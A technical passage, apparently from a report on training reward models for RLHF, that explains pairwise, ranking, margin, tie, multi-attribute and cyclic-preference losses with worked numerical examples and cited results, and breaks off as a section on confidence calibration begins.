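The size of the gradient with respect to the score gap is the probability that the model gave to the response the labeller rejected. If the preferred response scores 1.2 higher, the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.769. The loss is $-\log 0.769 = 0.263$ and the gradient is −0.231, where the minus sign means that widening the gap would lower the loss. If the preferred response instead scores 1.2 lower, the probability is 0.231, the loss is 1.463 and the gradient is −0.769. The gradient is therefore more than three times as large for the wrongly ordered pair.

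| Gap $r_w - r_l$ | Probability of the labeller's choice | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | −0.018 |
| 1.2 | 0.769 | 0.263 | −0.231 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| −1.2 | 0.231 | 1.463 | −0.769 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | −0.982 |

The more widely the model separates a pair's scores in the correct order, the less that pair affects training. At a margin of 4, the loss gradient with respect to the score difference is about 1/28 as large as when the scores are tied.

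When two responses are nearly equal in quality, each label still produces a gradient with a magnitude of around a half, but the gradients from conflicting labels partly cancel. If 55% of labellers prefer one response and 45% the other, the average gradient when the model scores both equally is only a tenth of what it would be if all the labellers agreed. A model needs many labels to learn such a small preference.

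Mislabelled pairs get the largest gradients when the model scores the better response far above the other. Suppose the model correctly scores one response 4 points above another, but the labeller picks the wrong one by accident. The recorded gap is then −4 and the gradient is −0.982, about 55 times as strong as it would be with the right label. The model would get the same gradient if the label were right and it had scored the better response 4 points too low relative to the other.

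The loss can still rank two responses correctly when a modest share of the labels are wrong. If a share $q$ of the labels favours one response, the gradients from the opposing labels cancel when $q(1-\sigma(\Delta)) = (1-q)\,\sigma(\Delta)$, which means $\sigma(\Delta) = q$. If one response is clearly better but 10% of the labels are wrong, the gap $\Delta$ settles at $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$, whereas with perfect labels it would keep growing. This assumes that many labels apply to the same comparison. A network that can memorise individual pairs may fit the wrong labels instead.

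A model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, which is a useful baseline for reading training logs. Losses on real human choices can stay close to it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared two formulas for predicting 1,812 human preferences. On held-out data, the formula based on total reward had a loss of 0.62, and the one based on regret had a loss of 0.57.

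### The hinge loss

The hinge loss, familiar from support vector machines, is an alternative that also depends only on the gap:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\; m - \Delta).$$

Here $m$ is a margin that the developer chooses. With $m = 1$, a gap of 1.2 has zero loss and zero gradient, so the pair no longer affects training. A gap of −1.2 has a loss of 2.2. Every pair inside the margin or in the wrong order has a gradient of −1, however large the error. A mislabelled pair therefore has no larger a gradient than a hard one, but it keeps that gradient after those of the easy, correctly labelled pairs have fallen to zero.

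The two losses differ most when labellers disagree. The logistic loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41 if 60% of labellers prefer a response, and at a gap of 2.94 if 95% prefer it. The hinge loss is lowest at a gap of $m$ in both cases, so it can teach a model which response most labellers prefer, but not how large the majority is. A developer who only wants to pick the best of several responses may not need to know the size of the majority. Reinforcement learning does use the size of the gaps, because it weighs reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

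### What the loss leaves undetermined

Suppose someone adds an amount $c(x)$ to every score, where $c$ depends on the prompt $x$ but not on the response. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so

$$\big(r(x,y_w)+c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_l)+c(x)\big) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

Adding any function $c$ of the prompt to the reward doesn't change the gap between the scores of two responses to that prompt, so the probability, the loss and the gradient also stay the same. A reward model could score every answer to a chemistry question around 50 and every poem around −20 and still have the lowest possible loss. Scores for responses to different prompts are therefore not directly comparable.

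Multiplying the scores changes the loss. If a model has a score gap of 1.2 on every pair and ranks 75% of pairs correctly, its average loss is $0.75 \times 0.263 + 0.25 \times 1.463 = 0.563$. Doubling all its scores widens the gaps to 2.4, which lowers the loss on each correct pair to 0.087 but raises it on each wrong pair to 2.487. The average rises to 0.687, hardly better than guessing, while the accuracy stays at 75%. The data therefore determine the scale of the scores, as long as the model gets some pairs wrong. If it ranked every training pair correctly, scaling up the scores would always reduce the training loss.

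Shifts and scaling also have different effects in reinforcement learning. The policy that maximises reward minus the weighted penalty has a known form, which Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, use in their analysis. In this report's notation it is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Adding $c(x)$ to the scores multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the policy moves further from its starting point.

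A shift in the rewards can still cause problems in practice. Many reinforcement learning algorithms sample a few responses and raise each one's probability in proportion to its reward. If a shift of 50 makes every reward positive, the algorithm raises the probability of good and bad responses alike, and the effect of the shift cancels only on average over many samples. A shift also breaks any rule that applies one cut-off to all prompts, such as discarding responses that score below zero.

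The simplest remedy is to centre the scores. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI added a constant to the scores of InstructGPT's reward model so that the labellers' demonstration answers averaged zero. A single constant fixes the overall level but leaves the differences between prompts. A developer can remove those by sampling several responses to each prompt and subtracting their average score.

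Another remedy adds a penalty on the sum of the two scores to the training loss:

$$L = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) + \eta\,(r_w + r_l)^2.$$

Suppose two responses score 9.2 and 8.0, with $\eta = 0.01$. The gap of 1.2 contributes 0.263 to the loss and the penalty contributes 2.96, so training pushes the scores down strongly. At 0.6 and −0.6, the gap is the same and the penalty is zero. For separate pairs, the penalty need not affect the gaps. But when a labeller ranks three or more responses to one prompt, the scores in every pair can sum to zero only if all the scores are zero, so the penalty also shrinks the gaps a little. The penalty also does not make scores comparable across prompts as measures of quality, because two terrible answers to one prompt and two excellent answers to another would both be centred on zero.

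Developers often normalise rewards before or during reinforcement learning by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that the same $\beta$ has a similar effect with different reward models. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, usually does this separately for the responses to each prompt. This removes any prompt-specific offset, but it also discards the absolute size of the gaps between scores, so a group of two responses that score 0.01 apart produces as strong a signal as a group of two that score 3 apart.

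A more radical option is to compare responses to different prompts. This would tie the offsets together, because $c(x)$ no longer cancels when the prompts differ. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that the theory doesn't require the two responses to share a prompt. In their experiments, reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons picked better responses than models trained on same-prompt comparisons. The advantage was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. However, the labels came from existing reward models, which can score any response on a single scale. People may find it much harder to compare responses to different prompts, such as a poem and a chemistry answer.

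### How one comparison per response can be enough

The Bradley-Terry model suits settings where a few players meet many times, such as Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. Sun and colleagues cite an analysis of 130 chatbots with more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per chatbot. Estimating the strengths of $N$ players from random matches requires at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. In reward modelling, each response is a player and typically appears in a single match, so $N$ responses provide only $N/2$ comparisons.

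Minimizing the pairwise loss would fail badly if every response had its own free score. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three items whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares item 1 with item 2 a thousand times and with item 3 only once. Item 3 has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it wins, raising its score further above item 1's always lowers the loss, so maximum likelihood puts item 3 infinitely far above item 1. A policy trained on these scores would then always choose item 3 because of a single lucky result.

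Reward models avoid this because the network computes every score from the text with the same weights, so a comparison between two answers about the Suez Canal also affects the scores of answers about Panama. Sports analysts use the same approach to rate a new team before its first match, from features such as its players and funding. According to Sun and colleagues, Springall extended the Bradley–Terry model in this way in 1973, computing each strength as a weighted sum of known features. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network and can score responses that nobody has compared.

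Sun and colleagues prove that such a network can recover the true preference probabilities. They assume a fixed embedding, which turns each prompt and response into a vector of $d$ numbers, and train a small network to compute a score from it. As the number of comparisons $n$ grows, the error in the predicted probabilities shrinks at a rate set mainly by

$$\phi_n \propto n^{-\frac{(1+a)s}{(1+a)s+d}}.$$

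Here $s$ measures how smoothly the true score varies with the embedding, and $a$, between 0 and 1, is larger when fewer pairs have a nearly certain winner. The full bound multiplies $\phi_n$ by the depth of the network and by $\log^2 n$. The error is a capped version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so one very bad prediction cannot make it infinite.

The proof needs several conditions:

- Labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a true score that depends only on the embedding and varies smoothly with it.
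- Few of the compared pairs have preference probabilities very close to 0 or 1.
- The network has bounded weights, many of them zero, and its depth and width grow suitably with the amount of data.
- Training gets close to the lowest loss that the network can reach.

Developers cannot check most of these conditions, and they usually train the backbone as well, so the embedding is not fixed. The guaranteed rate is also extremely slow for embeddings of realistic size. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 3.1 8B, the exponent is −1/1025 even with the favourable values $s = 2$ and $a = 1$, so halving $\phi_n$ would take $2^{1025}$ times as many comparisons. The theorem shows that sparse comparisons are no obstacle in principle, but it does not explain why a few tens of thousands of pairs are enough to train a useful reward model. A likely reason is that pretraining arranges the embeddings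 so that preferences depend on far fewer than 4,096 directions.

The result also applies to score gaps, though less evenly. Moving the preference probability from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the gap by 0.04, while moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes the gap by 0.70. Small errors in probabilities near 0 or 1 therefore become large errors in the gap, so Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in quality.

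Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that clear preferences are better. They study regret, the true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated score. To make the scores unique, they require the scores for each prompt to sum to zero. If $\varepsilon$ is the squared error of the estimated scores, regret is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ in general. When the best response almost always wins by a clear margin, the bound improves to nearly $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the two bounds are 0.1 and about 0.001, before multiplying by constants.

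The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different goals. Picking the best response requires only the right order, and when the true gap is wide, scoring errors are less likely to change that order. Estimating the size of a gap is easiest when labellers are divided, since a unanimous vote shows only that the gap is large.

### When labellers disagree

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as random. A longer version of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun et al., 2024) gives one set of assumptions that would justify this. Each response has a fixed true score, and each labeller adds a personal bias to each score and always chooses the response with the higher total. If the difference between a labeller's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of labellers who prefer one response is exactly the sigmoid of its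 true score minus the other's. A normal distribution would instead give the Thurstone model, which replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative normal curve.

On this account, a probability of 0.769 means that about 77% of labellers would choose the response. The same formula would hold if all labellers had identical tastes but chose inconsistently, each picking that response 77% of the time. The loss does not separate these cases, nor does it separate a population that mildly favours a response from one in which 60% love it and 40% find it offensive. The best score gap may be 0.41 for both populations, and a policy trained on the scores would serve the majority's taste.

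Another problem is that the assumed spread of biases is the same for every prompt, although labellers probably agree more about arithmetic than about poetry. A wrong digit that everyone notices would then produce a larger gap than a great improvement to a poem that only 70% of people appreciate. The gap measures agreement among labellers, so it measures how much better a response is only to the extent that the two are correlated.

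Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. This disagreement limits how well any reward model can predict a single label, but the limit depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If the same share of labellers were in the majority on every pair, that share would be about 84%, because $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$, and a perfect model would be right 84% of the time. If labellers were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a perfect model would be right only 73% of the time. InstructGPT's reward models, at 72.4% accuracy, were therefore anywhere from almost perfect to about 11 points short of the limit. Collecting several labels for each pair would show how the disagreement is spread.

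More varied responses can reduce disagreement as much as more careful labellers can. Suppose labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the gaps in true quality between paired responses are normally distributed around zero. Increasing the standard deviation of these gaps from 1 to 2 raises the share of labels that favour the truly better response from about 67% to about 78%.

Sun and colleagues tested how much such errors hurt by simulating labellers whose labels were wrong between 5% and 38% of the time. They compared the pairwise loss with a simpler method that ignores the pairing. It trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether each response won or lost its comparison, then uses the classifier's logit as the score. Each model picked the best of 500 responses, and the reward model that had supplied the labels scored the pick. The pairwise loss gave better results when fewer than 10%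 of labels were wrong, but it deteriorated faster as errors increased. Human errors are less regular than simulated ones. But if InstructGPT's labellers are typical, well over 10% of the labels in real preference data are wrong, and people may use the pairwise loss partly out of habit.

### Why a second pass over the data can hurt

Labellers usually judge each pair once, so the label records only which response won, even if 40% of people would have chosen the other. The loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores widens in the winner's favour, but it never reaches zero. On the first pass through the data (an epoch), the network can predict a pair's label only from what the pair has in common with others. On later passes, it can also lower the loss by memorising individual pairs and widening their gaps, including pairs with accidental or mistaken labels.

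The three-item example shows why stopping early helps. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all scores start equal, one step of gradient descent gives each item a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. Item 1 wins about 731 of its thousand matches against item 2 and loses 269, so its net total is about 461 after its loss to item 3, while item 3's total is 1. The order is therefore right after one step, and item 3 rises to the top only if training continues.

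They saw a similar pattern in neural networks when they trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. With the standard loss, the models began to overfit after one or two epochs. A 6-billion-parameter reward model generated the labels through the Bradley–Terry formula, so the experiment leaves out the systematic biases of human labellers and shows that random variation in labels is enough to cause overfitting.

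In *Command A* (2025), Cohere reports a "catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch over the same data", so it trained its reward model once on its main dataset and then on about 350,000 different, higher-quality examples. OpenAI had a related problem in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, when it tried to use one network as both reward model and policy. It had at most 60,000 labelled samples for the reward model but 2 million training episodes for the policy, so keeping the network good at both tasks meant repeating the labelled samples for many epochs, which led to overfitting.

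Soft labels are a partial remedy. They replace "this one won" with a target probability $t$, and the loss becomes

$$L = -t\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-t)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

With a target of $t$, the gradient is $\sigma(\Delta) - t$, which reaches zero at a finite gap of $\Delta = \log\big(t/(1-t)\big)$. Cohere used a target of 0.999 for its most reliable pairs, which stops the gap from growing beyond about 6.9. For reliable ties it used 0.5, which pulls the two scores together.

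After each epoch, Zhu and colleagues replace every label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. In their neural-network experiments, the prediction had a weight of 0.7, so a label of 1 and a prediction of 0.6 would give a new label of 0.72. Labels that fit the general pattern stay near 1, while labels that the model cannot predict from other pairs drift towards 0.5 and lose their influence. With this change, the loss on test data kept falling until training converged.

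These results seem to conflict with Malik and colleagues' success with a second epoch. This may be partly because Zhu and colleagues measured loss, while Malik and colleagues measured how often a model ranked responses correctly. Overfitting can widen the gaps between scores without changing their order. In the earlier example, doubling the model's scores raised its loss from 0.563 to 0.687, but it still ranked 75% of pairs correctly. A second epoch may therefore be safe for a model that only has to rank responses, even when it makes the preference probabilities worse.

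## Losses for full rankings, strength of preference and inconsistent preferences

The pairwise ranking loss uses only which response won each comparison. Labellers often provide more information. They may rank nine responses at once, say that one is much better rather than slightly better, or rate each response on several scales. Their choices may also form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. Researchers have designed losses for each of these cases, but the gains are often smaller or harder to explain than they first appear.

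### Rankings of several responses

InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine makes 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass trains the model on the same text eight times.

The pairs also contain less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, the order of A and C follows. There are 362,880 ways to rank nine responses, so a ranking contains at most about as much information as 18.5 yes-or-no answers. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) shows that, under a standard model of rankings, comparisons are independent if they share no responses. Nine responses provide only four such comparisons.

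Ouyang and colleagues solved the overfitting by putting all the pairs from a prompt into a single batch element. The network scores each of the $K$ responses once, and the loss then uses those scores in every pair:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i \succ j} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The sum covers every pair in which the labeller ranked $i$ above $j$. Nine responses take nine forward passes through the network, whereas handling their 36 pairs separately would take 72. Lambert explains that dividing by the number of pairs keeps prompts with more responses from dominating the loss. Without the division, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

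This loss still treats the pairs as independent comparisons. Suppose responses A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, three independent comparisons would have a 13% chance of forming a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a ranking cannot contain. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study of reward learning for robots, describes this approach as keeping the data but discarding the joint structure of the ranking.

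The Plackett–Luce model keeps that structure by building the ranking from the top. The labeller first picks the best of all the responses, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If $r_1$ is the score of the response ranked first, $r_2$ of the one ranked second and so on, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{PL}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

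Under Plackett–Luce, if three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top response comes first with probability 0.665, and the second then beats the third with probability 0.731. The correct order therefore has a probability of 0.486 and a loss of 0.721. The pairwise losses for the same ranking add up to 0.753. The two losses measure the probability of different events, so the lower number does not make Plackett–Luce better. For two responses, they are identical. *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) presents the pairwise and Plackett–Luce losses as alternatives for training a reward model, the first for pairs and the second for rankings.

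If labellers rank from the top down in this way, both losses lead to the same score gaps given enough data, because the Plackett–Luce probability that $i$ ranks above $j$ is exactly $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. The full ranking loss needs less data. For responses of equal quality, the usual large-sample formulas imply that the pairwise loss needs about 4% more rankings of three, or 14% more rankings of nine, to be equally precise. These figures are calculated, not measured, and may not hold for labellers who start by rejecting the worst answers. According to Lambert, the developers of Starling, an open chat model, used the Plackett–Luce loss for reward models with 7 and 34 billion parameters.

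### Strength of preference

A labeller who finds a response slightly better and one who finds it far better produce the same label. When Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 in 2023, it kept this difference by subtracting a margin $m$ from the score gap:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m).$$

The margin is larger when the labeller reports a stronger preference. For a gap of 1.2, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.263 to 0.598 and nearly doubles the size of the gradient, from 0.231 to 0.450, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Unlike the hinge loss, this loss still has a gradient when the gap exceeds the margin.

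The drawback is that the sigmoid of the gap no longer gives the probability of preference. Suppose 75% of labellers prefer one response and every label has a margin of 1. The plain loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10, whose sigmoid is 0.75. The margin loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.78, whose sigmoid is 0.86.

One way to avoid this is to multiply the loss by the strength of preference instead of subtracting a margin. This has the same effect as repeating the strong preferences in the dataset. If the strength is the same whichever response wins, the best reward gap for the pair is the same as under the plain loss.

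The measured gains from margins are modest. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports RewardBench scores for reward models built on Gemma 2B. Adding a margin raised the overall score from 68.2 to 70.2 with 400,000 training pairs, and from 64.2 to 66.1 with 40,000. On the smaller dataset, however, reasoning rose from 58.4 to 72.7 while safety fell from 66.2 to 56.8. Label smoothing, which penalises overconfident predictions and uses no information about strength of preference, reached 70.6 on the larger dataset but lowered the score to 61.1 on the smaller one. Some of the benefit of a margin may therefore come from changing how training treats easy and hard pairs, rather than from information about strength of preference.

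#### Margins without numerical grades

Margins of this kind depend on people grading their preferences consistently, and even labellers who agree on the better response may give different grades. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose showing a labeller two comparisons and asking which preference is stronger. If A is preferred to B more strongly than C is to D, the gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B:

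$$L = -\log \sigma\big((r_A - r_B) - \mathrm{sg}[r_C - r_D]\big).$$

Without the stop-gradient operator, training could lower the loss by reversing the order of C and D. The two comparisons can also come from different prompts.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Margins computed from these scores made training unstable, so the team capped the margins and computed them from a slowly updated copy of the policy. They simulated labels for preference strength by taking the difference between two responses' ratings in UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by language models.

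In one version, every preference appeared equally often as the stronger of two. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this version's accuracy on held-out preferences was about 8 percentage points higher than the nearest baseline's. It also beat a model that used the actual rating differences as margins. However, it became more accurate on weak preferences and less accurate on strong ones. When comparisons were paired at random, strong preferences appeared more often as the stronger of the two. This lowered accuracy, but the score gaps followed the rating differences more closely. The experiment does not show how well the method works for a separate reward model, or with human labellers, who would have to read four responses to give one answer.

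A margin can also come from the reward model itself. *ChARM*, a method that Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) designed for role-playing chatbots, keeps the language-modelling head and measures how surprising the model finds each response. The margin is

$$m = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}}(y_l) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}}(y_w),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}}$ is the sum of $-\log p$ over the response's tokens. If the model finds the rejected response less likely, the margin is positive and the loss demands a wider gap. If it finds the preferred response less likely, the margin is negative and a possibly mistaken label has less influence.

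This margin measures the model's confidence in the label, which may have little to do with how strongly anyone preferred the response. The formula also adds up losses over tokens, so longer rejected responses increase the margin. Fang and colleagues report that their full method improves on the Bradley–Terry model by 13% in ranking role-play responses. Because that method also adds training pairs selected from 20,000 unlabelled examples, the margin's own contribution is unclear.

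#### Ties

At the weak end of the scale, labellers have no preference at all. One standard extension of Bradley–Terry, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, gives ties their own probability. It uses a threshold $k > 1$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + k\,e^{r_j}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j - \log k).$$

This is the margin loss with $m = \log k$, except that the probability not assigned to a win for $i$ or $j$ goes to a tie. The three probabilities therefore add up to 1 and can still be read as the chances of each outcome. With $k = 5$ and equal scores, each response wins one time in six and the other two-thirds are ties. When the scores differ by 1.2, the higher-scoring response wins 40% of the time, loses 6% and ties 54%.

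*Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a reward model for generated videos using a Bradley–Terry loss with ties and a threshold of 5. The Bradley–Terry loss without ties often gave tied videos very different scores. With the tie-aware loss, those differences clustered near zero, while clearly preferred videos still scored much higher than their alternatives.

### Ratings on separate attributes

A comparison also omits how good the two responses are and why one was preferred. A pair of excellent answers can get the same label as a pair of terrible ones, and the label is the same whether the winner was more accurate or just shorter. Some datasets therefore include separate ratings of each response for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

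A reward model can learn these ratings by regression. Its head outputs one number per attribute, and the loss is the squared error:

$$L = \lVert W^\top h - a \rVert^2.$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ has a column of weights for each attribute and $a$ contains the ratings. If a response has a rating of 4 for correctness and 1 for verbosity, and the model predicts 3.5 and 2, the loss is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$. Adding a constant to all the predictions for a prompt changes this loss but not the pairwise loss, so training on ratings determines the offset between prompts, while training on pairs does not. This assumes that raters use the scale the same way for every prompt.

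Good ratings are scarce. HelpSteer2, which people rated, has about 20,000 examples, while UltraFeedback has 240,000 with ratings from a GPT model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose to train on ratings and preferences together:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(w^\top(h_w - h_l)\big) + \lVert W^\top h - a \rVert^2.$$

The ratings and the preference pairs can come from different datasets. Both heads use the same backbone, so scoring a response with both takes one forward pass.

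With 400,000 preference pairs, the pairwise head of the jointly trained Gemma model scored 72.8 on RewardBench, compared with 68.2 for the plain loss. With 40,000 pairs, the scores were 71.0 and 64.2. But the joint models also trained on the rated responses, so part of the gain may come from having more data. A fairer baseline would turn the ratings into extra preference pairs and train on those with the plain loss.

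Joint training helped the attribute head even more. The table shows the attribute head's RewardBench scores, using a simple average of the attributes as the overall score.

| Backbone | Preference pairs | Rated examples | Ratings only | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 240,000 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 20,000 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 240,000 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
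| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 20,000 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

A simple average is probably a poor way to combine attributes, since a more verbose answer is not always a better one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also trained a small network on the preference pairs to choose the weights. With the same backbone and data as the last row, this raised the score from 79.9 to 89.0, a gain of 9.1 points on top of the 13.9 from joint training. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 scored about the same, at 88.8.

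The paper gives two theoretical reasons why the heads should help each other. First, the slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, so an error of 0.2 in a score gap changes the preference probability by at most 0.05. Training that makes the scores more accurate therefore also improves the predicted preferences. Second, if preferred responses also tend to have higher ratings, the average attribute score is at least $c\,r - \varepsilon$, where $r$ is the pairwise score and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. This is only a lower bound, so the response with the higher pairwise score can still have the lower attribute score.

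### When only the order matters

Margins and ratings ask more of the data than the plain pairwise loss does. Sun and colleagues go the other way and ask what a developer can do without. Their classifier, which coped better than the pairwise loss when more than 10% of labels were wrong, needs only to put responses in the right order. Its loss for a pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma(s_w) - \log \sigma(-s_l),$$

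where $s$ is the classifier's logit. The first term trains it to label the winner as a winner, and the second to label the loser as a loser.

If the classifier labels both the winner and the loser correctly, $s_w$ is positive and $s_l$ is negative, so the order must be right. The chance of getting at least one label wrong is at most the sum of the two error rates. A classifier that mislabels 10% of winners and 10% of losers therefore orders at least 80% of pairs correctly, and probably more, because two positive logits can still be in the right order.

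The loss discards the identity of the opponent, so a very good response that lost to an excellent one gets the same label as a bad response that lost to a mediocre one. The classifier learns the chance of beating a typical opponent. This preserves the order of responses to a prompt if they all face the same mix of opponents, but it distorts the gaps between their scores. Suppose two responses have true scores of 2 and 0, and half of each one's opponents score 2 and half score 0. They win 69% and 31% of their comparisons, so their logits are 0.80 and −0.80, a gap of 1.6 instead of the true 2.

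As with the hinge loss, distorted gaps matter in reinforcement learning but not when picking the best of several responses, which is how Sun and colleagues evaluated their models. Any standard classifier can be used, because each response becomes a separate training example. On fixed embeddings, they used both a small neural network and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. At a fixed level of label noise, the classifiers also outperformed models trained with the pairwise loss at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

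Sun and colleagues also prove that a model which nearly always agrees with the labellers will usually agree with the true order, but real preference data fall far short of the theorem's conditions. When both of the theorem's error parameters are 0.05, the model must agree with 99.75% of the labels, and the labellers must be right more than 97% of the time on almost all pairs. The theorem then guarantees the correct order for at most 75% of pairs. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the experiments are much better evidence for the classifier than the theorem is.

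### Preferences that form a cycle

Models trained with any of these losses still give each response a score or a set of attribute scores, and developers rank responses by a single number. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no such numbers can match all three preferences, because they would have to satisfy $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$. Any ranking gets at most two of the three right. If the three preferences are equally common and equally strong, the pairwise loss is lowest when all the scores are equal, and the model's predictions are then no better than guessing.

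A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Full rankings like InstructGPT's rule out cycles in one labeller's preferences among the responses to a prompt, but the majority's preferences can still be cyclic.

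Some apparent cycles are noise. If three responses are equally good and each pair gets one random label, the labels form a cycle a quarter of the time. Showing that a cycle is real would take many labels for each pair, with a clear majority in each.

The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, can represent cycles because it gives each response a vector instead of a score. In the simplest version, response $i$ has two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the log-odds that people prefer it to response $j$ are

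$$s(i \succ j) = \lambda\,(a_i b_j - b_i a_j).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a non-negative scale that the model computes from the prompt. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of $s$, so the two preference probabilities add to 1. If $b$ is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to $\lambda(a_i - a_j)$, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

To represent a cycle, the model can place the responses at equal distances around a circle:

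$$A = (1,\,0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\; 0.866), \qquad C = (-0.5,\,-0.866).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, $s$ is 0.866 for A over B, B over C and C over A, so each preference has a probability of 70%. Raising $\lambda$ to 3 increases each probability to 93%. Larger versions use several pairs of numbers per response and add up the results. With enough pairs, the model can represent any table of pairwise log-odds in which swapping two responses reverses the sign.

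The model processes each response once and compares the vectors with simple arithmetic, so it needs no more network runs than a scalar model and far fewer than PairRM.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the model on cycles built from UltraFeedback, using criteria such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly on all four datasets, while Bradley–Terry models scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. The test pairs were different from the training pairs but came from the same datasets. The experiment confirms that vectors can represent cycles that scores cannot, but because the cycles were constructed, it does not measure how often real ones occur.

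On RewardBench, the General Preference Model raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 with a Gemma 2B backbone, and from 90.6 to 91.9 with Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt in the benchmark has only one pair of responses, so a scalar score could get every pair right, and the gains can't come from handling cycles in the benchmark. The vectors may instead make training easier or help the model learn from inconsistent training data. The reported gains are for whichever of four vector sizes scored best on RewardBench, so they look slightly larger than they would on new data.

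Reinforcement learning needs one reward per response, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues average the log-odds that a response is preferred to each of several responses from the current policy. The reward then depends on what the policy usually writes. If it mostly writes A, C gets a high reward because it is preferred to A. Once C becomes common, B gets a high reward because it is preferred to C. They prove that, under certain conditions, the average of the policies from successive rounds approaches a policy that no other can beat by much.

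In all 12 comparisons, policies trained with the General Preference Model beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers more often than policies trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model did, according to an automated judge. But such judges tend to favour long answers, and the General Preference Model policies wrote longer ones. After a statistical correction for length, they did worse than the Bradley–Terry policies in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

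## How confidence-calibration models are built and trained

Calibration models learn from answers labelled right or wrong, whereas reward models learn from people's preferences. Calibration models range in size from a formula with one adjustable number to a fine-tuned transformer. All of them need a signal that varies with correctness, such as the language model's own probabilities, its hidden states, the text of the question and answer, or the agreement among several answers to the same question.

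The language model's own probabilities come free with the answer. For an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, the usual measure is the length-normalised likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

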